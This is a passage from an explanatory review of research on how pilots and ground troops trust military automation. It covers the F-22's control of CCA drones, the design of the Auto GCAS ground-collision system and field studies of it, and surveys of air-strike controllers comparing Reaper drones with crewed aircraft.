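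The pilots also saw advantages. An autonomous wingman could attack the most dangerous targets, carry extra weapons and sensors, or jam the missile batteries that threatened the human pilot. A pilot could want these advantages and still not want to manage the wingman, just as a diver could doubt a mine-hunting vehicle but prefer it to swimming into the minefield.

Two features of the interviews make the answers harder to interpret. Pilots were asked to name the "biggest trust barrier", so even an enthusiastic pilot had to name a worry, and the number who named workload doesn't measure how many would refuse a wingman. The pilots had also just spent most of the interview on ground collision avoidance, where false alarms were a familiar complaint. That could easily have made them think of interference when they read about a similar system for the air. It would explain less about their answers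 on the wingman, which resembles ground collision avoidance much less. Asking half of the pilots about the future systems first would have been a simple check.

### The wingman takes off

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A, a collaborative combat aircraft built by Anduril, in flight for the first time. The drones had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but the fighter pilots did not control them. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot gave general tactical orders to the single drone, and its software carried them out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This closely resembles the hypothetical wingman in the written description that the pilots had read roughly ten years earlier.

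The Air Force has ordered two drone designs into production and wants at least 500 drones by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air. It is still unclear how many drones one person will manage. Proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

According to that article, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December that the mental load on operators in general is already overwhelming, and that the service risks "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything. He wants the decisions left to the pilot to be simple and largely intuitive, even if the technology behind them is complicated.

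The pilot's workload depends heavily on the number of drones. If each one needs a five-second decision once a minute, three drones take up a quarter of the pilot's time and eight take up two thirds. The workload could be heavier in practice because the decisions would not arrive at regular intervals. After a missile launch, all eight drones might need orders at once, just when the pilot most needs to look after their own aircraft. The workload could also be much lighter if one order covered the whole group. October's flight used only one drone, so it can't show how heavy the workload would be with several.

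Cropsey's warning agrees with what the pilots said but does not independently confirm it. He is responsible for buying and developing the aircraft, and he was talking about an unsolved problem. He may also know the earlier research. Measurements of how well pilots fly and fight with one, three and eight drones would be strong evidence.

Interviews with naval aviators produced similar findings on workload. For *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*, Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen Navy and Marine Corps pilots of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, most of whom had over 1,000 flight hours. The pilots were interested in more automation, particularly for landing in dust or on a ship in turbulent wind, but wary of complexity that would distract them from the mission. Few had experience of teaming with uncrewed aircraft. Most technology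 at the time reached level 2 at best on a five-level scale of how much a pilot can do with an uncrewed aircraft. At level 2, the pilot receives the aircraft's pictures and data. Future programmes were expected to reach level 4, at which the pilot also controls the aircraft's flight and sensors, except for take-off and landing.

All the pilots wanted a human involved when a system controlling their own aircraft made critical decisions, such as whether to engage a target. Some, mostly those with experience of newer and more dependable automation, would also accept a supervisory role in which the machine acts and the human can step in. One pilot from an older aircraft did not even like other pilots taking the controls. This suggests that people's willingness to hand over decisions depends on the machines they have used, although pilots of newer aircraft may differ in other ways. All eleven interviewees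 who had used early automation said it had affected their trust. Several of the researchers worked for companies that develop training technology, so their conclusion that pilots need more and better training deserves some caution. It is still sensible, because pilots described misunderstanding a system at first and trusting it after they had learned its limits through practice.

### Trusting a wingman that nobody has flown with

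In a 2025 interview for TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy strike fighter instructor, described a pilot's wings as a sign of trust because they show that the wearer has completed the same training and will behave predictably. Pilots can also ask each other after a flight why they did something. Jbeily wants a comparable basis for trusting drones. He expects simulation to play a large part, partly because a drone may be hundreds of miles from the pilot directing it, but he insists on some live flying.

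Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also recommends simulations and exercises. He says in Stassis (2026), *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time". Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force planned to bring its drones into a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time.

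Unlike a colleague, a drone may come back from maintenance with an update that changes how it reacts to a threat. On the other hand, two drones with the same software should behave more alike than two graduates of the same flying school, so a pilot who has worked with one may know a good deal about how the next will behave.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which a fighter pilot's trust in one drone could affect trust in the whole group, although experienced pilots distinguished between the drones. When one drone fails, whether it is a mistake to lose trust in the others (the "pull-down effect") depends on the cause. If the drone has a damaged sensor, the pilot should keep using the others, but if its software misread the situation, all the others may be about to do the same because they are similar. Lyons, one of the researchers, warned that the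 sample was small and that others need to repeat the study.

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might still trust it if it acted unethically while it was learning. If it did so once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision, but doubted that they could.

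This attitude could be a problem for commanders. A pilot who makes allowances for a new system might keep using it after a failure that should ground it. A pilot who feels like the system's parent also has far less influence over it than a parent has over a child, since the manufacturer and the Air Force decide what the software learns. The study rests on 14 interviews about imagined teammates, so it is too early to say that pilots would behave this way. It does show that trust need not fall after every failure, contrary to what the simple smoothing model of trust predicts.

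### What answers about unfamiliar systems can predict

People answer hypothetical questions by combining what they know with what they imagine, so the most dependable parts of the interviews are probably the pilots' statements about work they knew well. When they said that an air collision system might interfere with a battle-damage check, they were describing a manoeuvre they had flown, and the conflict follows from what the manoeuvre requires. An engineer can add that check directly to the test programme.

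Interviews are much less dependable for predicting how much pilots will trust a finished system. After the interviews, an expert showed most of the pilots a test video in which the air collision system worked during a close, high-speed pass, and the researchers noticed that trust rose almost at once. This was an informal observation, and a successful test is one-sided evidence. But if one short video can change a pilot's opinion, the earlier opinion was a poor forecast of what that pilot would think after a year of flying with the system. In the wider programme, trust in ground collision avoidance rose from moderate at best to very high within three years, as pilots gained experience and the system saved lives.

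It is hard to predict whether pilots will be too pessimistic, because they picture the bad automation of earlier aircraft, or too optimistic, because a written description leaves out the faults. The workload of managing a drone wingman is especially hard to imagine because it depends on the display, the number of drones and how often each one needs an order, none of which a pilot could have known around 2016.

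The interviews also provide little evidence about reliance on autonomous systems. A pilot may praise the concept and then leave the drone circling at a safe distance because of being constantly too busy to give it a task.

The Air Force can now measure how far such answers can be trusted. It could survey the F-22 pilots who will first direct these drones, asking the earlier question about the biggest barrier to trust before their training and again after fifty flights. It would need to record how they used the drones in between and include the pilots who dropped out.

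## Field studies of an automatic system that F-16 pilots already use

The F-16 pilots who tried to imagine an autonomous wingman were already used to a system that could take the controls from them. When a crash is seconds away, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then gives control back. Researchers on acceptance rarely find operators who, like these pilots, know a system, could die if it fails, and can switch it off.

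Auto GCAS performs a single fixed action, so it is automated rather than autonomous. Its level of automation is still very high, because it acts without needing the pilot's approval.

### How the system works

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot loses track of which way is up, is concentrating on a target, or faints in a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions cause roughly half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article for the same laboratory, gives the same share of deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, possibly because the 26% includes other types of aircraft.

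Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain why that was not enough in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Warning systems are prone to false alarms, a pilot may misread a warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly, and a pilot who has fainted can't respond at all. Such blackouts incapacitate a pilot for 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). In a 45-degree dive at 450 knots, an aircraft loses almost 2,000 metres of height in the first 12 seconds and about 4,400 metres over the full 27 seconds.

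Auto GCAS works in five steps:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the ground ahead.
3. As a crash becomes more likely, two chevrons (arrowheads) on the pilot's head-up display move together, which lets the pilot anticipate that the system is about to act.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, or five times the normal force of gravity.
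5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Air Force Reserve Command describes the roll as abrupt. It should still feel familiar, because pilots learn the same wings-level pull-up in training.

The Air Force Research Laboratory finished its flight tests of Auto GCAS in the autumn of 2010. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If it had failed more often than about once in 550 attempts, the testers would very probably have seen at least one failure. This result applies only to the conditions they tested. The laboratory's better-known figure, that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, also accounts for crashes in which the system can't help or stays inactive on purpose.

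### Three rules, with the ground last

The designers ranked three rules. The first, "do no harm," means the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. The second, "do not impede," means it must not interfere with the mission. Avoiding a collision comes third, even though that is the system's purpose.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements that follow from the first two rules. To avoid harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting component has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. To avoid interference, the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to choose the level of protection or turn the system off.

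These exceptions leave pilots unprotected in some situations. In December 2014, an F-16 pilot in the Middle East lost his bearings on a landing approach and hit the ground, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Auto GCAS might not have saved him, because it stays inactive during landings, although the magazine calls it the cure for such accidents.

The best argument for ranking avoiding interference above preventing collisions is that pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes, but interferes so often that 30% of pilots switch it off. Another would prevent only 90%, but every pilot leaves it on. If all the pilots are equally likely to crash, the first version prevents about 69% of crashes across the fleet and the second prevents 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why engineers who wanted to save the most lives might choose that ranking.

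### Measuring the nuisance budget

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention. Whether an intervention is untimely depends on the pilot, so the Auto GCAS engineers had to find out when pilots would pull up on their own. Earlier projects had measured this as height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS engineers measured it as time.

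Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit. They then rated how anxious they had felt when they pulled up. The ratings helped the engineers spot runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the moment when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's strongest recovery would clear the ground.

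For example, an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 116 metres of height every second. If its strongest recovery uses 300 metres, the recovery must start at least 300 metres above the ground. The table shows four pilots flying this dive, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Pilot | Height at pull-up | Time left before the last possible moment | Anxiety (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
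| A | 580 m | 2.4 seconds | 1 |
| B | 540 m | 2.1 seconds | 3 |
| C | 520 m | 1.9 seconds | 3 |
| D | 485 m | 1.6 seconds | 4 |

Pilot A felt almost no anxiety and probably pulled up well before reaching a real limit, so an engineer might repeat that run. Pilot D waited longest, so none of the four should find the system premature if it never starts earlier than D would. This gives a nuisance budget of 1.6 seconds.

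Designers can use this margin to allow for errors in the terrain map. If the map could be wrong by 50 metres, the system can start 0.4 seconds early to be safe, and no pilot will mind. If the map could be wrong by 250 metres, the system would have to start 2.2 seconds early, and most of these pilots would be annoyed. A system with a poor map must therefore either start early enough to annoy pilots or risk starting too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The accuracy of the map therefore affects acceptance as well as safety.

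The example also shows why a time threshold works better than a height threshold. The diving aircraft loses 185 metres in 1.6 seconds. If the designers used a 185-metre threshold for every dive, an aircraft descending at only 10 degrees would start its recovery 4.6 seconds early, when most pilots would see no danger.

Lyons and colleagues report that pilots accept a recovery if it is both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring capability, which differs between types of aircraft. They argue that the timing rule is the same for every type. If so, engineers could reuse it for other fighters and adjust only for each aircraft's aerodynamics.

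The budget has a limitation, though, because pilots leave themselves more room in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing quickly. A system timed to suit the boldest pilot on a clear day will act later than most pilots would want in cloud. Acting later won't annoy anybody, but it leaves less room for an error in the map.

### Fifteen test pilots at Edwards

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, all with extensive experience of Auto GCAS. The interviews probably took place in 2013 or 2014, because a companion paper on the system's engineers, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues), came out in 2014, and the Air Force cleared the pilots' results for release in April 2015.

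The pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes and experiences. Interviewers then questioned them for 20 to 60 minutes about how their trust had changed and why. The researchers looked for common themes using grounded theory, in which analysts build categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list.

False alarms mattered most to the pilots, who didn't want a machine to interfere with a mission. They became much more accepting of Auto GCAS once they had seen that it would not. They also trusted it because it had performed reliably in tests, the chevrons helped them anticipate it, and it pulled up the way they would.

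These reasons are sensible, but 15 interviews can't show how much each one mattered. The system had all of these features, so nobody knows whether the pilots would have trusted it as much without the chevrons, or with an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since several worked for NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had developed Auto GCAS with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Test pilots also differ from ordinary pilots, because they fly systems to find their faults, and they had watched this one work far more often than an ordinary pilot would.

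Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much, believing it will always help, might fly more aggressively or use it as a tool in combat. The chevrons could encourage this, because they show how close the aircraft is to the point where the system would take over to prevent a crash. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they had before.

### Pilots in operational squadrons

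The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that researchers planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and sent out a large online survey in April. This was probably April 2015, when many of the pilots would have had the system for only a few months.

In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 142 operational fighter pilots. The factors related to trust fell into three groups: human factors, the situation, and learned trust, which comes from a person's experience and knowledge of a system. This finding agrees with earlier laboratory research.

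Only 17 of the pilots (about 12%) had experienced an activation. The other 125 had never felt the system take over, so their trust must have come mainly from briefings, the chevrons, other pilots' stories and the fact that the system had not interfered with their flying. This is normal for a safety system, just as most drivers trust an airbag they have never seen inflate. With only 17 pilots in one group, a comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only a large difference in trust, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

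Interviews could reveal the reasons for such answers. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots, most likely in 2015. The researchers asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether it had changed how they flew. The researchers conclude that the system was generally well received and that pilots trusted it appropriately.

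Pilots kept this trust in proportion partly because they had a healthy scepticism towards the system, credited it with saving lives, and attributed its faults to hardware problems. Blaming the hardware is reasonable if that is where the fault lies. But a software fault would affect every F-16 running the same version, as it would in a group of similar drones, and the pilots would be wrongly reassured.

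Researchers can't easily establish from interviews that pilots' trust is "appropriate". They would have to compare what pilots believe about the system with what it does, for example by asking them whether it would save them on a landing approach or with a failed component. A pilot could get half of those answers wrong and still say "I trust it, but I don't depend on it", which sounds well calibrated.

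The interviews produced two results that the researchers had not anticipated. The first was that activations did not harm a pilot's reputation. Fighter squadrons are competitive, and a pilot might expect some teasing after a computer had to pull the aircraft out of a dive. Embarrassment would have given pilots a reason to switch the system off even if it worked well. It would be useful to know whether this tolerance extends to a pilot who triggers the system three times in a month. The pilots were also describing their own culture to outsiders, and may have been reluctant to admit that anyone would tease a colleague who had nearly died.

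The second was that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. The test-pilot study had raised this possibility, and the interviews in operational squadrons gave it some support, though the researchers describe only a potential for change. A pilot at low level could use the gap between the chevrons to judge how much lower it is safe to go.

If Auto GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many potentially fatal dives to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the 98% stays the same. Engineers estimated it from past accidents, in which pilots were mostly disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Deliberately flying close to the ground would put the aircraft more often in situations where a small map error matters most. The Air Force could check whether pilots now fly lower by using flight recordings to compare how close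 the same pilots came to the ground before and after the chevrons arrived. Interviews can't settle this, because people are poor judges of gradual changes in their own habits.

Ho and colleagues called their study longitudinal, but its first year alone can't show how trust develops. Lyons later summarised a rise in trust over three years. In that time pilots gained experience, heard of new saves, and joined or left the squadrons, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

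### Testing the acceptance model on 142 pilots

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) applied the technology acceptance model to survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. The 2016 article has the same number of pilots, and the data almost certainly come from the same survey, so agreement between the two articles would not be independent confirmation.

The study used structural equation modelling, which tests a diagram of several causes at once. Researchers can't observe perceived usefulness directly, so they ask several survey questions about it. The software treats whatever the answers have in common as the pilot's underlying opinion and the rest as noise. The researcher draws an arrow for each proposed cause, such as one from ease of use to usefulness and another from usefulness to use. The software finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the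 correlations in the answers. If even those reproduce the correlations badly, the diagram is probably wrong.

An arrow's path coefficient measures its strength. On the usual standardised scale, a coefficient of 0.3 from ease of use to usefulness would mean that pilots who rate ease of use one standard deviation above average tend to rate usefulness 0.3 standard deviations above average. By a common rule of thumb, about 0.3 is medium and 0.5 or more is large.

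For Auto GCAS, the path from ease of use to usefulness was statistically significant but medium-sized, and the path from usefulness to use was strong. With illustrative coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6, the effect of ease of use that passes through usefulness would be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Making the system much easier to use would barely change how many pilots used it, and convincing them that it was useful would have a considerably larger effect.

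Ease of use plausibly had a weak role because the pilot only has to understand the chevrons, choose a protection level and know how to interrupt a recovery. It could matter far more for a drone wingman that needs orders throughout a fight, so it would be a mistake to apply the ranking to other machines.

The model also can't show the direction of cause and effect. Pilots may leave Auto GCAS on because they find it useful, or they may come to find it useful because it is on and causes no trouble. Either would produce a strong correlation when pilots answer all the questions at once. Pilots who like to be consistent could strengthen the correlation further by giving similar answers to similar questions. The sample of 142 people is also fairly small for a method that estimates many quantities together.

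Still, use is a better measure of acceptance for F-16 pilots, who can turn the system off, than for sailors whose standing orders require them to use a system. The most direct evidence would be records of whether the system was on during thousands of ordinary flights. Pilots' own reports are weaker evidence, particularly if the squadron commander expects everyone to leave the system on.

### The save record and the videos

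Auto GCAS had saved two pilots within four months of September 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By 2016 the Air Force had the software on more than 600 F-16s, and in May of that year it recorded the fourth save of a pilot and aircraft, according to Air Combat Command. A later official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the total at at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported. The company was selling the system to Israel, but its figures are each only one higher than the laboratory's. There is probably one more pilot than aircraft because one F-16 was a two-seater.

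Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a disoriented pilot might have noticed the ground a second later and recovered unaided. The count also omits crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The first four saves took about 20 months, and the next eight took more than ten years. If the chevrons had tempted many pilots into reckless flying, saves might have become more frequent. But a dozen events are too few to rule out chance, and they don't include pilots who flew closer to the ground without needing to be saved.

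The system's fourth save became the best known. In May 2016 a pilot with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness while practising air combat with an instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. Vision usually narrows gradually before a blackout, but Ocho noticed no narrowing. He remembered "just waking up and hearing 'recover'", according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. By then the system had rolled his aircraft upright and lifted its nose with a few thousand feet to spare. O'Sullivan, who saw it happen, told Air Force Reserve Command that the system was valuable and worked as intended. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) noted that the video from Ocho's head-up display became public in September.

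For the large majority of pilots, who had never felt an activation, a video like this was the closest they came to experiencing one. It shows how late the system acts and how hard it pulls. Ho and colleagues found that pilots' trust was based partly on the lives the system had saved, and in the following year's interviews, a test video of the related air collision system raised trust almost at once. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of the videos from that of the saves themselves, or from squadron gossip about them. Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing the recording to half of a group of new F-16 pilots before a survey and to the other half afterwards.

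Videos can also raise trust too far. A successful recovery produces a recording and a grateful pilot who can talk about it, but a landing approach on which the system stayed inactive may produce neither. A squadron that watches only successes learns what the system can do but not its limits, so also showing a case outside those limits would probably calibrate pilots' trust better.

Armed forces have also responded to the record, though adopting a system is little evidence of what pilots think of it. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work on its own version, and the Americans released software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

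### One action, and a pilot who acts first

Auto GCAS is about as easy to accept as an autonomous system could be. It is designed to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which the pilot also wants, and everybody can see afterwards whether it worked. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system uses no machine learning and acts only after a human pilot would have. Pilots therefore seldom have to accept a decision they disagree with. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many such systems as supervisors that let the pilot fly without interruption until safety is at risk.

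A system with more freedom has no such clear boundary. D'Urso (2026) reported in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that in July 2026 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA were flight-testing F-16s that AI software can fly under human supervision. When software chooses how to attack another aircraft, no single moment marks the last point at which the pilot would have done the same thing, and two good pilots may disagree about whether it chose well. Engineers could still ask pilots to fly the task first and record what they do, but they would get a range of acceptable tactics rather than a time in seconds.

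Trust in optionally piloted aircraft may also vary more from one flight to the next than trust in Auto GCAS. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023 and described how trust forms, persists or declines as conditions change. A pilot working with such an aircraft has many chances to adjust how much to delegate, while an F-16 pilot can go years without feeling Auto GCAS intervene. Pilots can also disagree about aids against disorientation, one of the dangers that Auto GCAS addresses. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports large differences among 13 pilots, most of them with military experience, in their views of cockpit technology.

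The results should apply best to other fighters with the same kind of system. Naval aviation will soon offer a way to test this, because the US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Super Hornets already have a system that warns the pilot of terrain, but the Navy told Congress that an automatic one "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that a related automatic system for the older Hornet improves safety without changing pilots' habits. The interviews about the chevrons are a reason to check that claim against flight recordings.

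A system that intervenes only at the last moment would be harder to use on a warship. On a fighter, it can wait until the last second or two because the aircraft can change direction almost at once and the terrain is fixed and mapped. A large ship may need several minutes to turn clear, and the other ship may also turn in that time. The collision rules also require a ship that has to give way to act early, so a system that waited until a good officer would already have turned would break them. An uncrewed vessel also has nobody aboard who could act before the system does.

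## Opinion surveys of ground troops, cadets and soldiers

A soldier who calls for an air strike has less control than an F-16 pilot who can switch off Auto GCAS, because someone else flies the aircraft, perhaps from a base thousands of miles away. Researchers have surveyed American troops about this arrangement, and have asked Australian cadets and soldiers at US Army exercises about weapons that might not need a pilot.

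### A pilot overhead or a pilot far away

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned people who help direct air strikes for US ground troops. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who have the authority to direct an aircraft's attack, and others were joint fires observers, who pass on information about targets. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports about 450 participants from all the services. Their earlier article, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016), reports about 500 surveys and interviews. The researchers recruited participants at bases across the country, through veterans' groups and on social media, and used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others.

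The drones in the survey were mainly the Predator and the Reaper, missile-carrying aircraft that crews on the ground fly by remote control. They are not autonomous in any important sense, since a person decides where they go and when they fire. The survey therefore compared aircraft with a pilot on board to aircraft with a pilot on the ground, and it is a poor guide to what troops think of machines that choose their own targets.

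Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission and civilians. A passage quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% preferred a crewed aircraft when aircrew and ground troops both faced high risk. Another passage, quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), reports that almost 90% preferred one when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high.

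The 63% result is more surprising, because most respondents wanted a pilot in the aircraft even when the aircrew were in danger, a situation in which a drone has an obvious advantage. The other 37% includes respondents who had no preference as well as those who preferred drones.

Respondents could add an explanation, and more than 100 named a specific aircraft without being asked. Of these write-ins, 48% were for the A-10, a slow, low-flying jet designed to support ground troops, and 13% were for the AC-130 gunship. In interviews, one controller said, "The guy in the seat is more important than the platform." Controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning confidence in a pilot who had trained for the job and had "skin in the game".

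Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers in interviews whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot aboard. The controllers chose the one with a pilot, giving up nine additional aircraft of the same type with the same gun. Askonas and Howard object that the question played on affection for a famous aircraft, and that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten cars. Both readings are possible, since nobody had worked with a remotely piloted A-10.

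### Had the controllers worked with drones?

Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft as a controller in Iraq. He and Askonas suspected that most respondents had hardly ever worked with an armed drone. Few armed drones were available outside special operations units before about 2010, and the Marine Corps still had none of its own in 2018. Most respondents had also not been in the scenario behind the 63%, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops.

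In their defence, Macdonald and Schneider reported several tests of whether experience made a difference:

- Service in Iraq or Afghanistan had no statistically significant relationship with preference, and neither did having controlled an armed drone in combat.
- On average, respondents had directed drones in 20% of their controls, meaning the occasions when they directed an aircraft. Those above the average were slightly more favourable to drones (p = 0.308).
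- Respondents had met the crew face to face before 12% of controls with crewed aircraft and 6% with drones. They had spoken by phone before 30% and 13%.
- Among those with more than average contact with drone crews, the shares who preferred drones or had no preference doubled (p = 0.1146).

A p-value of 0.308 means that if experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time, so it remains unclear whether experience matters. The 20% average is also hard to interpret. It could mean that everyone used drones for one control in five, or that a fifth of the respondents worked only with drones and the rest never did.

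The result for personal contact is the most useful of these for a commander, who can easily introduce controllers to drone crews before an operation, though it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Contact itself may not explain the result, because controllers who already liked drones may have sought out their crews, and special operations units had both more contact and more practice. For security reasons, Macdonald and Schneider did not ask controllers whether they belonged to such units.

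### What demand for Reapers can show

Anderson and the eight others who replied in April 2018 included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, an Army drone pilot and a Marine infantry officer. They argued that the war against Islamic State had made the survey out of date. A unit commander described "endless demand" for Predators and Reapers over Raqqa, although other aircraft were available. At Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them, and some landed within 25 metres of them. At Manbij in Syria, the drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's air strikes.

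This is evidence of what controllers did, which hypothetical scenarios cannot provide. People who refused to trust Reapers would be very unlikely to ask for missiles 25 metres from their own side. But controllers may have chosen the Reaper for practical reasons. The Hellfire has a small warhead, and the Reaper can stay over a street for hours, while the smallest guided bombs that fighters usually carried could have killed the troops the fighters were protecting. A controller might still have preferred a Hellfire from an aircraft with a pilot aboard.

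The overall strike figures are ambiguous too. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region but made only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Anderson and colleagues point out that drone strikes grew alongside strikes by crewed aircraft, and that drones helped in 81% of all strikes, often by finding the target for a fighter. But controllers could still have preferred fighters for the strike itself, even if they were happy to use drones to find targets. Data on what controllers requested when drones and crewed aircraft were both overhead with similar weapons would be more conclusive than either argument.

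Askonas and Howard's comparison of friendly-fire incidents also needs to account for the number of strikes. They found one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone hitting US troops, against dozens for crewed aircraft, and they acknowledge that crewed aircraft were more numerous. If "dozens" means 24 and drones made 8% of the strikes, drones would have caused about two incidents had they been as dangerous per strike as crewed aircraft. One incident is too close to two to show that drones were safer, but it doesn't support the fear that they were more dangerous.

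The drone crews' objections to the sample were stronger. Fires observers were not qualified to control an attack, so their opinions should not be counted as those of people who control attacks. About half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, and therefore less neutral than Macdonald and Schneider had assumed. Snowball sampling can also fill a survey with friends who think alike. The drone crews also had an interest, since they were defending their own reputation.

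Macdonald and Schneider replied to Askonas and Howard that they had studied where the controllers' perceptions came from and had never tried to establish whether those perceptions were correct. They called the results a "snapshot" and accepted that preferences could change. They also separated confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, which they defined as willingness to use it. Most researchers would call that willingness "acceptance". The distinction allows for a controller who thinks a Reaper would probably hit the target but still asks for an A-10. They returned to the subject in a later article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

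The two sides disagreed less about the 2014 answers than about the policy that should follow. The original article had urged policymakers to reconsider their commitment to an uncrewed future. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) argued for building better drones instead, because one of the controllers' complaints was about an engineering problem, the remote pilot's narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield through a camera. A wider view might remove that complaint, but it would not satisfy a controller who wants the pilot to share the danger.

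Later wars have changed the choice soldiers face. According to the Hoover Institution, where Schneider is now a fellow, the picture of drone war as expensive aircraft flown from across the globe now looks out of date. Cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles matter more in Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine's outnumbered army increasingly holds its front line with machines. This shows that soldiers will depend on drones when they have to, but not that they would turn down a crewed aircraft if offered one. The pilot of a small quadcopter may also be only a few kilometres away and in danger, and so share some of the infantry's risk, which the American controllers felt was missing with the Reaper.

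### Australian cadets and four kinds of robot

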